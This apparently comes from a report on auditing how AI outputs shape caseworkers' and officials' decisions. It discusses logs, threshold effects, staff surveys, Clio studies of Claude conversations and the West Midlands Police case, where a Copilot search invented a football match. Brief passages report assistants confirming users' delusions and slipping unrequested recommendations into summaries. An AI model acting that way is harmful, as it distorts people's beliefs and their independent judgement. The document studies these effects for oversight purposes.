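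A timestamp shows when someone recorded a step, which may be later than when they took it, as when a caseworker records a grant she promised by phone the day before. The log's format can also cause problems. *Decision Trace Schema* notes that XES, a standard for event logs, has no built-in way to express how attributes relate to each other, so analysts have to repeat details of the screen at each event. Pinto and colleagues visited nurses and doctors to diagram the screening process, then checked the diagram against hospital data.

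### Cases just above and below a threshold

If a tool recommends a grant for applicants who score 60 points or more, applicants with 59 and 60 points probably have almost the same need but get opposite recommendations. A sudden jump at 60 points in the share of applicants who receive grants is therefore good evidence that the recommendation affects decisions.

Suppose caseworkers approve 14 of the 40 applicants who score 58 or 59 (35%) and 30 of the 40 who score 60 or 61 (75%). Elsewhere on the scale, the approval rate rises by about 1 percentage point per point of score, so the two-point difference in average score would account for only about 2 of the 40 percentage points. The recommendation probably explains most of the rest, although with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 20 to 60 percentage points.

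Angelova and colleagues found that release rates in the bail data fell sharply where the recommendation changed from release to detention, even though judges often overrode it.

The comparison applies only to cases near the line. The score might have no effect on a household with 15 points, whose file is weak anyway. The method also fails if staff can push a favoured applicant from 59 to 60 by entering the arrears generously, because the two groups then differ in more than their recommendation. If caseworkers must write a page of justification to approve anyone below 60, the jump also includes the effect of that extra work. The hotline in Allegheny County had this problem, because the "mandatory" label and the need for a supervisor's approval began at the same score.

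### What the records leave out

A log records only what happens inside the system that keeps it, so it misses conversations between colleagues. If a caseworker pastes a file into a chat assistant on her phone, the office's log won't record it. When she enters the result in the office's system, the log may record 300 words appearing in one second. An auditor can infer that she pasted them, but not whether they came from the assistant, a template or her own notes.

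Tools made of several AI agents leave additional gaps in the logs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when agents share a decision, no single log captures all of it.

Even with complete logs, it can be difficult to tell which step produced the output. An auditor might change the result of one step, rerun the rest and see whether the output changes. Mahale shows how this can fail. Suppose a search returns *a*, which is 0 or 1 and counts for half of the final score. A later step returns *b*, which counts for the other half. In 90% of runs *b* equals *a*, but in the rest it is the opposite, 1 − *a*. In those runs the final score is

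½*a* + ½(1 − *a*) = ½,

whatever the search finds. The auditor would see no change and might conclude that the search was irrelevant, although it affected the score in two ways that cancelled out. To recognise such a case, she needs a record of the random choices the system made in the original run.

Logs don't show what the caseworker would have decided without the score, so the auditor has to estimate it from other cases, such as those from a silent period, when scores were produced but not shown to caseworkers, or those just on the other side of a score threshold.

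### Logging as surveillance of staff

If a log records how long a caseworker reads each file and which words she deletes, managers could use it to set quotas or to discipline anyone who seems slow. This is a serious objection to such logs, and auditors should share it because monitoring changes the behaviour they want to measure. A caseworker who knows that the office tracks reading time may leave files open while she does something else. If overrides count against her, she may follow scores she thinks are wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a principle of good oversight that people can override a system without harming their careers.

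Much of the data an audit needs describes the system rather than the caseworker. The score, the system version and the screen contents reveal little about her, and her decision and reasons belong in the case file anyway. To assess the output's influence, auditors also need records of when she saw it and whether she opened the file, but they rarely need every keystroke.

The office can replace names with codes that only the auditor can link to people, and publish results by team. It can limit detailed logging to a few sample weeks and agree with staff beforehand that managers may not use the data to assess performance. In an office of 12 caseworkers, though, colleagues may still recognise someone from her results.

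Deciding how long to keep the logs is a harder compromise. If the office deletes them after six months, the minimum period in the AI Act, someone who appeals in the eighth month will find no record of what the caseworker saw. But if the office keeps them for years, it prolongs the monitoring of staff and stores more personal data about applicants. Logs that nobody can alter protect against tampering, but they conflict with the GDPR's rules on erasing personal data. One solution is to keep names and case details in a separate store that the office can erase, and to put only a reference to them in the permanent log.

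## Evidence on general-purpose assistants in everyday decisions

If a caseworker in the housing office asks a chat assistant on her own phone whether mould counts as an emergency, the office's logs don't record it. The assistant's provider has the whole conversation but doesn't know what she then decided. Evidence on such uses is therefore scattered. Providers' conversation data cover many people in little depth, staff can describe their own habits when asked, and a few mistakes have led to official inquiries that traced an assistant's answer through to a decision.

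For privacy reasons, researchers seldom read users' conversations with AI assistants directly. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has a tool called Clio that uses a language model to read each conversation and answer set questions about it. Clio then groups similar conversations, and researchers study each group's size and description.

### The stakes of the tasks people bring to Claude

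*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to analyse a random sample of 249,834 conversations from the Claude website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample covers free and paid consumer accounts but excludes AI agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers at Stanford University wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them and supplied the grouped results.

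One question concerns a task's criticality. The model considers how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do. It then chooses one of four tiers:

| Tier | Meaning | Example in the model's instructions | Share of rated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private, reversible, little at stake | Personal notes | 20% |
| Operational | Moderate stakes within a team | A draft team presentation | 24% |
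| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo or matters greatly inside the organisation | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% |
| High stakes | Irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact | A contract with legal liability | 12% |

The top two tiers make up 56% of the rated conversations, a share Shao and colleagues consider surprisingly high, and about 37% of the whole sample. The shares differ because the model left 34% of all conversations unrated, having found no task with clear stakes in them.

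If the tiers count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average rated conversation scores

1 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.44 + 3 × 0.12 = 1.48.

Legal and financial guidance averages 2.14, business support 1.75, software development 1.37, and personal health and lifestyle guidance 1.19. The health and lifestyle average may be low because the scale takes into account how many other people a task affects. A decision about whether to see a doctor about a lump affects hardly anyone else, though it may matter more to the person making it than any client email.

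The unrated third of the sample is a problem for an auditor because it may include conversations that affect decisions. The instructions exclude casual chat, open-ended exploration and "pure Q&A with no deliverable" from rating. The caseworker's question about mould produces an answer but no document, so the model might well leave it unrated, even if the answer determines whether a family gets a grant.

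The tiers also describe the task rather than the assistant's part in it. If a caseworker has already refused an application and asks Claude to correct the grammar of her letter, the task is consequential, but Claude has no influence on the refusal.

### Who leads and who decides

Shao and colleagues also had the model rate human agency on a five-level scale, from tasks the AI handles alone to tasks that need a person's continuous involvement. The model rated 72% of conversations at the fourth level, where the human leads and the AI assists, and 18.2% at the two lowest levels. Those two levels were more common for making presentations (58.7%) and converting documents between formats (53.3%) than for personal medical guidance (4.9%).

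The fourth level means only that the AI needs human input to complete the task, so the last figure doesn't show that people rarely let Claude make medical decisions for them. For example, a woman might describe her symptoms over six messages, answer the assistant's questions and then do what it recommends. She has supplied a lot of input and may have led the conversation, but she may still have taken her decision directly from the assistant.

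The model also classified conversations by what users did with the output. It labelled 21% of conversations about ephemeral tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes tasks as direct use, in which the user appears to take the output unchanged. It labelled 46% of ephemeral and 52% of high-stakes conversations as adaptation, in which the user reworks the output substantially. Adaptation was most common in the consequential tier, at 60%. Shao and colleagues conclude that users mostly transform and question what they receive.

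The labels are weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest. Users can adapt an output by sending Claude further messages, so a caseworker who asks it to make a draft refusal shorter and friendlier might count as adapting it, even though the reasons for the refusal stay the same. The model also infers direct use partly from the absence of follow-up questions, but a user who copies an answer into a case note may leave the same transcript as one who thinks the answer is wrong and closes the window. Shao and colleagues point out that people may edit an output after the conversation ends, so unmodified use is probably rarer than the data indicate.

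In the high-stakes tier, 21% of users mainly ask for explanations, compared with 11% in the consequential tier, while adaptation is less common. In its results section, the paper interprets this as users examining the output closely before they rely on it. In its discussion section, it suggests that the same shift might weaken human oversight where it matters most, because fewer people rework or criticise the output. The two interpretations differ mainly in what users do after leaving the chat, which the data don't cover.

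The classifier can also miss mistakes. It found friction, such as a misunderstanding or an incorrect output, in 49.7% of conversations, and attributed 8.3% of these to information the AI had invented, which is about 4% of the whole sample. The true share could be much higher, because if the user believes the invented information, it causes no visible trouble in the conversation. The classifier might still recognise it as false, but it has only the transcript and can't check facts outside it.

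### Personal decisions and signs of regret

For Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, the concern was whether conversations could lead people away from an accurate view of their situation or from their own values. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used Clio on 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller model first removed conversations with no bearing on the question. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of potential harm:

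- reality distortion, as when the assistant confirms a delusion;
- value judgement distortion, as when a user lets it decide whether she is a good person;
- action distortion, as when a user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values.

Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, and the other two each occurred in 0.01% to 0.1%. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on healthcare and wellness, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in conversations where people make personal decisions.

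These ratings concern what could happen. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the assistant had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). They think both figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

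In one group of conversations, users asked an assistant for romantic messages, received the exact wording along with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending it, and came back for the next step. Some conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges. Because the users kept returning, the researchers had an unusually clear view of how they used the advice. The users appeared to send the texts more or less unchanged. An auditor with permission to read a caseworker's chats could look for similar follow-up messages, such as "I refused it, what do I tell the family?"

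The severity scale is less useful in an office. A user reaches the severe level for actions only by handing over many decisions in different areas of life. A caseworker who asks the assistant once whether to refuse one household, and follows its suggestion, would rank lower, even though that suggestion decided the household's case.

An AI output can also reach people who did not ask for it. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who values a local forest but lacks the time to write a public comment on plans to clear it, so she asks an AI system to draft one. If she submits a draft that misstates her views, the officials who weigh the comments receive the AI's error under her name.

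Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This finding comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, not from the sample of 1.5 million. It is a reason not to accept staff satisfaction as evidence that an assistant's influence is sound. In the same feedback data, the share of conversations with this potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but it is unclear whether behaviour changed or different people began to give feedback.

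### How well the classifiers were tested

All these percentages depend on a language model's judgement, which received only limited testing. For each question, Shao and colleagues compared the model's answers with their own on ten public conversations from another dataset. Accuracy was 56% at first, and they rewrote the model's instructions until it reached 100%. That result is weak evidence because they tested the final instructions on the same ten conversations they had used to improve them. Even on ten new conversations, a classifier that is right 74% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The researchers also couldn't check any labels against the Claude conversations, which they never saw.

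Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their main classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Their first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so it lost at least one in ten of the conversations they were looking for.

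Grouping conversations also hides the order of events within them. Lepine and colleagues criticise Clio for obscuring how an exchange develops from turn to turn and when the topic changes. This order can be decisive for an audit. A caseworker who asks for arguments against a grant before reading the file is using the assistant differently from one who asks afterwards to test her own view, but both might appear in the group "assessing benefit applications".

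### Asking staff about unapproved use

The consumer data probably include people who use a personal account for work without telling their employer. An auditor can rarely tell from a conversation whether the employer knows, and so has to ask staff.

Asking staff "Do you use AI at work?" is too vague, partly because they may not count a quick question on a phone as work. It is better to ask about something specific and recent, such as "In the last five working days, did you put any details of a case into a chat assistant?" A second question should cover where the assistant's answer went, because an answer copied into a case note can reach the supervisor, while one the caseworker only read may not.

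Staff who have broken a rule have a reason to lie. Survey researchers have a way to protect them, called randomised response. Each person tosses a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes" regardless of the truth, and anyone who gets tails answers honestly. A "yes" then incriminates nobody. If *p* is the true share of users and *y* the share of "yes" answers, then on average

*y* = ½ + ½*p*, so *p* = 2*y* − 1.

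Suppose 120 of the city's 200 housing staff answer "yes". Then *y* is 0.6 and the estimated share of users is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 34%. The coin makes this estimate much less precise than one based on honest answers to a direct question. If the auditor surveyed only the office's 12 caseworkers, the margin of error would be about 55 percentage points in either direction, so it would be better to talk to them in confidence.

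An audit that relies on asking managers can miss AI use. In January 2026 the head of a large English police force told a parliamentary committee that his force did not use AI, although others in the force already knew that someone there had used it.

### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, whose supporters were not allowed to attend. Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, in which the police, the council and others advise on event safety, had decided on the ban after West Midlands Police recommended it. The deciding factor for the police was their assessment of disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, some of the police's key claims about Amsterdam came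 from a query to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, gives the preliminary findings of a separate inquiry, which he led as chief inspector of constabulary. His team obtained about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Together, the two accounts allow a fairly close reconstruction:

| Date in October 2025 | What the police gave the group | Accuracy | What the group did |
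|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | An oral briefing | Broadly accurate, apart from a detail about burned flags | On 9 October, its chair asked for a clearer rationale |
| 10 | A letter to the chair | Several false or exaggerated claims, some from an AI search | Met again on 16 October |
| 16 | A second oral briefing | Didn't repeat the letter's errors | Decided to exclude away fans |
| 24 | A written report | Repeated the letter's errors and added others, including an invented match | Considered the matter afresh, and the ban stood |

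The invented match was between Maccabi and West Ham United, supposedly on 9 November 2023. One of Cooke's interviewees said it came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

This is indirect entry over several steps. A staff member searched for information, a senior officer compiled it into a report, and the advisory group read the report and made the decision. The AI output entered through someone who wasn't in charge of the decision, so if an auditor had asked the group's members whether they had used AI, they could all have honestly said no.

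### The checks that failed

The person who made the search was the first who could have checked the AI's output. In an August update, the IOPC (2026), which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, set out an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The investigation is still under way, and the allegation is not a finding.

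The force also had a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but Cooke found that not all the material in the written report had passed through it and that the operation's intelligence commander had no part in preparing the report.

The most senior level of the force approved the report with the invented match still in it. The Home Affairs Committee also criticises the advisory group, because the events in Amsterdam were on public record and its members could have questioned the police's account.

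The group's chair twice asked for better evidence. Each time, the police replied with a document containing more false claims than the oral briefing before it. Staff may be most likely to turn to an assistant when they are asked for written reasons, because they need more material quickly and already know which conclusion it should support. In the housing office, the equivalent would be the note a caseworker writes after her supervisor queries a refusal.

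Some of the report's errors did not come from AI. The report claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, which the chief constable later described to the committee as a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the figure was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police said that the one person who ended up in a canal was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. A reader could not have told from the wording which of the report's errors came from Copilot, which from a misunderstood video call and which from guesswork.

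### How the search came to light

The police didn't find the problem themselves. In late November, *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police disputed parts of the written report. The committee then asked Craig Guildford, the chief constable, about the West Ham match. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he told the committee that the force didn't use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He corrected this by letter on 12 January, after Cooke's inspection prompted the force to investigate.

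The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. It also saw evidence suggesting that the use was unauthorised and that those involved didn't initially disclose it to him. Cooke's inspectors found out about Copilot by interviewing other people in the force.

The record was also incomplete. An officer had turned his handwritten notes of the video call with the Dutch police into an email and then thrown the notes away, so the inspectors couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said. If the force had kept the notes and the Copilot conversation, the inspectors could have compared each claim with its source.

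### Whether Copilot changed the decision

The inquiries establish that an AI output reached the decision-makers, but it is much less certain that it changed the outcome. The group had not heard about the West Ham match when it decided on 16 October. The IOPC nevertheless says the written report of 24 October underpinned the ban, which could be true only of the later reconsideration.

The errors in the letter of 10 October are more likely to have influenced the group's decision, because the letter's recipient chaired the meeting six days later. Cooke adds that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation. If so, the AI output could have made the police more insistent even at a meeting where nobody repeated it. He thinks the strength of the police case left the group little or no option but to agree.

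But the chair's request of 9 October shows that the police already preferred a match without away fans. Unless officers had read the Copilot results by then, the results served to justify a preference they already held. The police also had genuine intelligence of high tension, including a call among some local people to arm themselves. Cooke attributes the one-sided evidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An assistant that supplies false support for such a belief can make it harder to change without having caused it. The group might well have reached the same decision without Copilot.

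The inspectorate's full report has since been published. It recommends new guidance under which event organisers and members of advisory groups would declare any use of AI tools and always have a person verify the material, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also asks chief constables to add quality checks to intelligence work that uses AI. Verification looks more dependable than declaration, which relies on the person who used the tool, and the person who used Copilot apparently had no permission to. Anyone with a list of past fixtures could have found the invented match without knowing where it came from.

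### The incidents nobody hears about

One documented case proves that an assistant's answer can travel from a staff member's search to a public decision. It can't show how often this happens. The number of incidents that become known is roughly

known incidents = *U* × *e* × *d* × *t*,

where *U* is the number of uses that feed into a decision, *e* the share that introduce an error, *d* the share of those errors that someone detects, and *t* the share of detected errors that someone traces to AI. Suppose a city's staff use assistants in 300 decisions a year, 5% of the uses introduce an error, colleagues detect a fifth of the errors, and they trace a third of those to AI. The city would expect one known incident. It would also expect one if staff used assistants in 1,500 decisions and only 1% of the uses introduced an error.

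For the football match, the last two shares were exceptionally high. The ban drew national and international attention, journalists obtained the report and contacted the Dutch police, and both a parliamentary committee and an inspectorate could demand documents. A family denied a housing grant because of an invented rule would have no such attention or investigation to help them. The refusal letter would probably state the rule as fact, and the family might have no reason to suspect that it didn't exist.

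Uses that cause no error also go unnoticed. If an assistant correctly tells a caseworker that a court date makes a case urgent, and she approves a grant she would otherwise have refused, the assistant has influenced the decision as much as a hallucination could have. Newspapers are unlikely to report this, and the caseworker has little reason to mention it if her office forbids such tools.

Known incidents are also skewed towards errors that someone can disprove. If a report cites a match that never happened, anyone can check the date and the two clubs against the records. An omission is harder to catch. Cooke notes that West Midlands Police apparently spoke only to the Dutch, and not to police in other places where Maccabi had played more recently. If an assistant had listed the Maccabi matches where there was trouble and left out the peaceful ones, every sentence in the report could have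 been true, and the journalists would have had no false claim to refute.

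## Whether methods for stable work apply to general-purpose AI

When the housing office bought its scoring tool, an auditor could work out in advance where to look for its influence, because the tool produced one kind of output and displayed it in one place. A chat assistant may produce a summary in one case, a calculation in another and nothing in a third. Most audit methods assume something about the tool, its users or the order of the work. Whether a method still applies depends on which assumptions it relies on and how the office uses the AI system.

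### Three ways to use one language model

An office can use a language model for one fixed step. Whenever a clerk files an application, software sends the file to the model with the same instructions, and the model's half-page summary appears above the score. Caseworkers can't ask the model for anything else.

The office can also give caseworkers an open chat assistant. They can type whatever they want into it at any point in a case, or not use it at all.

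A third option is an agent, a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Suppose the office tells an agent to prepare each application for a decision. For one household, it reads the file and writes a recommendation. For another, it first asks the household for a missing bank statement and searches court records for the landlord's name.

| Assumption | Methods that need it | Fixed step | Open chat assistant | Agent |
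|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known goals | Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) | Holds | Holds for the office's goals, fails for the purpose of each question | Holds for the overall goal, fails for subgoals the agent sets |
| Known users | Cognitive task analysis, field studies, experiments | Holds | Fails if staff use private accounts | Holds for whoever starts the agent, may fail for those who receive its work |
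| Fixed form of output | Weight of advice, agreement rates, threshold comparisons | Partly holds: always a summary, but in varying words | Fails | Fails |
| Use at known steps | HTA, SHERPA, silent periods | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Information that flows one way | Information-flow maps | Holds | Fails | Usually fails |
| Unchanging behaviour of the tool | Silent periods, before-and-after comparisons | Fails when the provider updates the model | Fails in the same way | Fails in the same way |
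| Visible use | Logs, override rates, process mining | Holds | Fails on private accounts | Holds if the office keeps the agent's records |

An auditor can treat a language model that writes summaries at a fixed step much like the scoring tool. She can list the summary in a task analysis, draw it on a map and hide it in half the cases. But measures designed for scores don't work on text, and the provider may update the model halfway through a comparison. If the update comes in June, the difference between spring and autumn combines the effect of showing summaries with the effect of changing them.

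These methods are hardest to apply to the open assistant. A silent period is impossible, for example, because the assistant produces nothing until someone asks. Interviews and observation are also less reliable. In *Understanding Cognitive Work*, Sanderson (2017) requires the data for a cognitive task analysis to come from qualified people who face authentic demands and use representative tools. It is hard to say which tool is representative when 12 caseworkers use three products and word their questions differently.

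An agent can be easier to audit than a chat assistant, because software can record each step the agent takes, while a conversation on a private phone leaves nothing in the office's records. But the agent may take different steps on two similar applications, so one task analysis won't describe both.

Randomised trials of access need the fewest of these assumptions. If the office gives the assistant to a random half of its teams, the auditor can compare refusal rates without knowing what anyone typed. Private use of assistants in the other teams would still shrink the measured difference. Suppose using an assistant raises a caseworker's refusal rate by 6 percentage points, and that 80% of caseworkers with access use it while 30% of the others use one on their phones. The auditor would find a difference of only about (0.8 − 0.3) × 6 = 3 points, and couldn't tell from the trial which uses caused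 it.

### Stable constraints instead of stable steps

The table omits cognitive work analysis because that method needs none of the seven assumptions in full. Vicente's *Task Analysis, Cognitive Task Analysis, Cognitive Work Analysis* explains that neither task analysis nor cognitive task analysis can deal with unanticipated demands, and that researchers introduced cognitive work analysis for systems where such demands occur.

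The method grew out of a study of accidents that Naikar describes in *Cognitive Work Analysis* (2011). In the 1960s, Rasmussen's group at Risø found that accidents happened even when the equipment was extremely reliable. The researchers examined 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport, and attributed about three quarters to human error. The errors arose in unfamiliar situations that designers couldn't have foreseen, so nobody could have written procedures for those situations. In nearly all cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system.

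An analyst therefore describes constraints, which Naikar defines as limits on behaviour that people must respect for the system to perform effectively. People can choose many different sequences of steps within these limits. Some constraints come from the system's purposes, because acting against them is always unacceptable. Others come from its physical resources, which make any action beyond their capabilities impossible.

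The method thus assumes that the constraints are stable, even if the steps are not. A chat assistant doesn't change the housing office's purposes, but it makes what the office's resources can do less stable. Nobody can list everything the assistant is capable of, and next month's version may be capable of more. The source of surprise also differs. In the accidents, workers with familiar instruments faced an unfamiliar situation, whereas in the housing office the assistant is unfamiliar even when the application is ordinary.

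A change in software affects the lower levels of the method's five-level hierarchy more than the upper ones. *Wanted* (1999), a commentary on rival ways of analysing work, recommends the hierarchy because it doesn't depend on particular events or devices. The entries "Keep households from losing their homes" and "establish need" still apply whatever software the office buys, so an auditor can keep them and revise only the entries that list resources and their capabilities.

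Naikar and Elix (2016) find in *Integrated System Design* that cognitive work analysis can help people change what they do, but doesn't necessarily accommodate changes in who does it. They cite surgical teams that reassign tasks when complications arise, and a fire department where informal authority moves quickly to whoever has the relevant expertise. An AI agent could change the division of work just as often, by checking the documents itself in one case and asking the clerk to check them in the next. Naikar and Elix propose a diagram of all the ways a system could organise its work, but leave validating it to future research.

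### Entry points that the earlier analyses miss

Suppose the housing office keeps its scoring tool and also gives a caseworker an approved chat assistant for three tasks. An auditor who relies on the task analysis and map from before the assistant arrived would miss the following:

| Task | What the earlier analyses record | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising files | The caseworker reads the file | She may read only the summary, which could leave out the eviction date |
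| Checking documents | A clerk checks them without AI | The assistant may overlook a scanned doctor's letter, and the caseworker then asks the household to send it again |
| Drafting reasons | The caseworker writes the note herself | The draft may contain reasons she hadn't thought of, which the supervisor reads as hers |

The document check can do harm even when no one is refused. If the household faces eviction in 10 days and the office waits 14 days for a letter it already has, the household loses its home while its case is still open. An auditor who examines only grants and refusals won't find this harm.

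The assistant's answers can also end up as inputs to the scoring tool. Suppose the caseworker asks it to find the rent arrears in a landlord's letter, and it answers €1,200 when the figure in the letter is €2,100. She types the wrong figure into the form, and the score falls from 62 to 55. Someone who tested the scoring tool would find nothing wrong with it.

Showing the score only after the caseworker has saved her note no longer ensures that the note is free of AI influence, because the assistant's draft can still shape it. Even if she asks only for a summary, the assistant may add that the household "doesn't appear to meet the urgency requirement". This gives her an unrequested recommendation at a step where the office meant her to form her own view.

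The agreement rate could even mislead the auditor about the direction of change. If the assistant persuades caseworkers to depart from the score more often, the rate falls, and the office appears to have become more independent of AI.

### Repeated exchange on a map without cycles

The Information Flow Model allows no cycles, so an analyst has to unroll a conversation by drawing every message as a new site. Suppose a caseworker and the assistant exchange *n* questions and answers about a file. Each question can draw on the file and on all earlier messages, and each answer can draw on all the messages before it. The first question and answer have one input each, the second have three each, and so on. The total number of links is

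2 × (1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1)) = 2*n*².

Six exchanges produce 12 sites and 72 links, and 20 produce 40 sites and 800 links. The whole grant process previously had only four channels.

The main problem is that an auditor can no longer use the map to rule anything out. An auditor learns most from a missing path, but here a path leads from every message to every later one and then to the note. The analyst also can't draw the map until the conversation is over, and it describes only that conversation. The labour of drawing the links matters less, because software could do it.

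Chiodo and colleagues explain why treating the conversation as one final choice by the caseworker fails in practice. A planner that asks 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent in theory to one that presents a single list of every possible result, but that list could have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, too many for a person to read.

They also see an advantage in repeated exchange. Each question to the person shows something about what the system is doing at that point, which divides one large black box into several smaller ones. But repeated exchange also makes responsibility for the result harder to assign. For an auditor, a stored transcript of six exchanges may therefore be better evidence than a single summary, even though it gives a worse map of where AI outputs entered the decision.

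A workable compromise is to divide the conversation at a few key moments, such as when the caseworker first opens the file, when she first writes down a view and when she saves the note. All messages between two of these moments form one site. The map stays small and still records whether the assistant gave advice before she had a view of her own. The auditor can read the transcript to find which message supplied a particular reason.

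### New tools change the work

Even a careful analysis done to prepare for a new tool can become outdated because the tool changes the work. Woods and Dekker (2000), in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, argue that new technology redefines the roles of people and machines, shifts the sources of error and excellence, and often puts more pressure on staff. They also argue that technology now changes so quickly that the field's usual shortcuts, including task analysis, have largely become oversimplifications.

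Suppose the assistant in the housing office cuts the time for writing a note from 20 minutes to five. A caseworker who handles five cases a day saves 75 minutes, and her manager raises the daily number to seven. She now has less time to read each file and relies more on summaries. Her supervisor used to recognise a hurried refusal by its clumsy note, but all the notes are now fluent. The list of operations made before the change could still be correct, although nearly every operation now has a different effect.

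An analyst who studies a tool before people use it has to describe work that doesn't exist yet, which researchers call the envisioned-world problem. They identify four difficulties. The future work could take several forms, and any description of it leaves out most of the detail. Predictions can depart from the evidence on how people actually use technology. And a tool's advocates tend to be too confident that it will have the effects they predict and no others.

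The Swedish assessment of the recruitment tool had the same problem when it predicted how shortlist meetings would use a ranking. Such predictions are still useful as a record of what to check later.

Woods and Dekker want techniques that produce evidence about human performance before anyone builds the final system. One candidate is the "staged world", which Sanderson describes as a way to make investigations more efficient while keeping them authentic. The housing office could give caseworkers the new assistant and files from closed cases for a day and watch what they do. That would reveal some of the unplanned uses, but not what happens six months later, when the manager has increased their caseloads.

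### Whether findings about automation carry over

Even where a method still works, an auditor may not be able to rely on earlier findings made with it. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, warn that classical findings on automation come exclusively from trained operators in bounded domains. One such finding is the lumberjack effect: the more a system does for people, the better they perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Generative AI automates all four of Parasuraman's stages at once, for untrained users and in unrestricted domains. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the old effects persist, intensify or change.

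Only some of these new conditions apply to the housing office. The caseworker has not been trained to use the assistant, but she knows the grant rules and works with a form, a file and a supervisor. A tenant who asks the same assistant whether to appeal resembles the operators in the older studies less than the caseworker does.

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, put more trust in the older findings. They compare decades of research on automation with recent studies of generative AI and find the same four problems in both:

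- people move from producing work to evaluating it;
- the tool reorganises their workflow in unhelpful ways;
- suggestions interrupt them;
- easy tasks become easier and hard ones harder.

In one experiment, programmers who used the coding assistant Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than those with ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. In another study, programmers faced with many suggestions scanned for certain keywords or structures instead of reading everything. A caseworker might check a draft the same way, looking for the right name and date without following its reasoning.

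These parallels are plausible, but they don't settle the question Pak and colleagues raise. Simkute and colleagues focus mainly on programming and lost productivity, and the models in those experiments were much weaker than today's. Simkute and colleagues also set out to find parallels, so they were less likely to notice an effect with no precedent.

The trials with planted errors provide some evidence that the older research applies to general-purpose AI. Doctors who received flawed recommendations from ChatGPT did worse than doctors who received sound ones, so automation bias probably persists with the new technology. But the participants were trained professionals working on written cases, so although the tool was new, the users and the domain were close to those in the older research. An auditor can reasonably expect caseworkers to accept some wrong answers, but she shouldn't use a percentage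 from those trials as an estimate for her office.

### How ready the methods are

Furniss is more confident. In Human Reliability's article, he writes that "The methodology is ready", meaning HTA and SHERPA with his additions for AI. He may well be right about a model in a fixed step. His list of failures also covers mistakes typical of language models. He has heard of an AI system that was asked for patterns in incident reports and returned hundreds of incidents involving glass, although the reports only mentioned equipment with glass parts.

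An analyst can look for that failure only if she knows that someone uses the system to search incident reports. In SHERPA, she assigns failures to operations she has already listed, and Furniss's worked example of a valve has seven steps in a fixed order. For a general-purpose assistant, she could list the ten most common uses, but she would not analyze any others.

In 2023, some human factors researchers proposed applying the field's methods to artificial general intelligence before it arrived, because they feared that controls designed afterwards would come too late. They acknowledged that little published work showed how to do this, and some in the field doubted that such AI was possible. The proposal may help designers, but auditors of AI influence need to observe users and compare decisions, which they can't do before the system exists.

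In *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Cathy O'Neil and her colleagues offer a more practical approach. They think language models are hard to audit because people use them for so many things, not because the technology is complex. They would therefore audit one use at a time, starting with the highest-stakes uses. People affected by the system and experts in the field would discuss in nontechnical language who could be harmed and how.

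Their approach requires the auditor to know how and why people use the technology, who they are and whom it affects. In the housing office, she would first have to discover that caseworkers ask about mould. Auditing each use separately can also miss errors that pass from one use to another. If the assistant leaves a doctor's letter out of a summary, and the caseworker then asks it in the same conversation to draft a refusal based on that summary, the draft may match the summary but omit the letter too. An audit of drafting alone could miss this error and conclude that the assistant drafts well.

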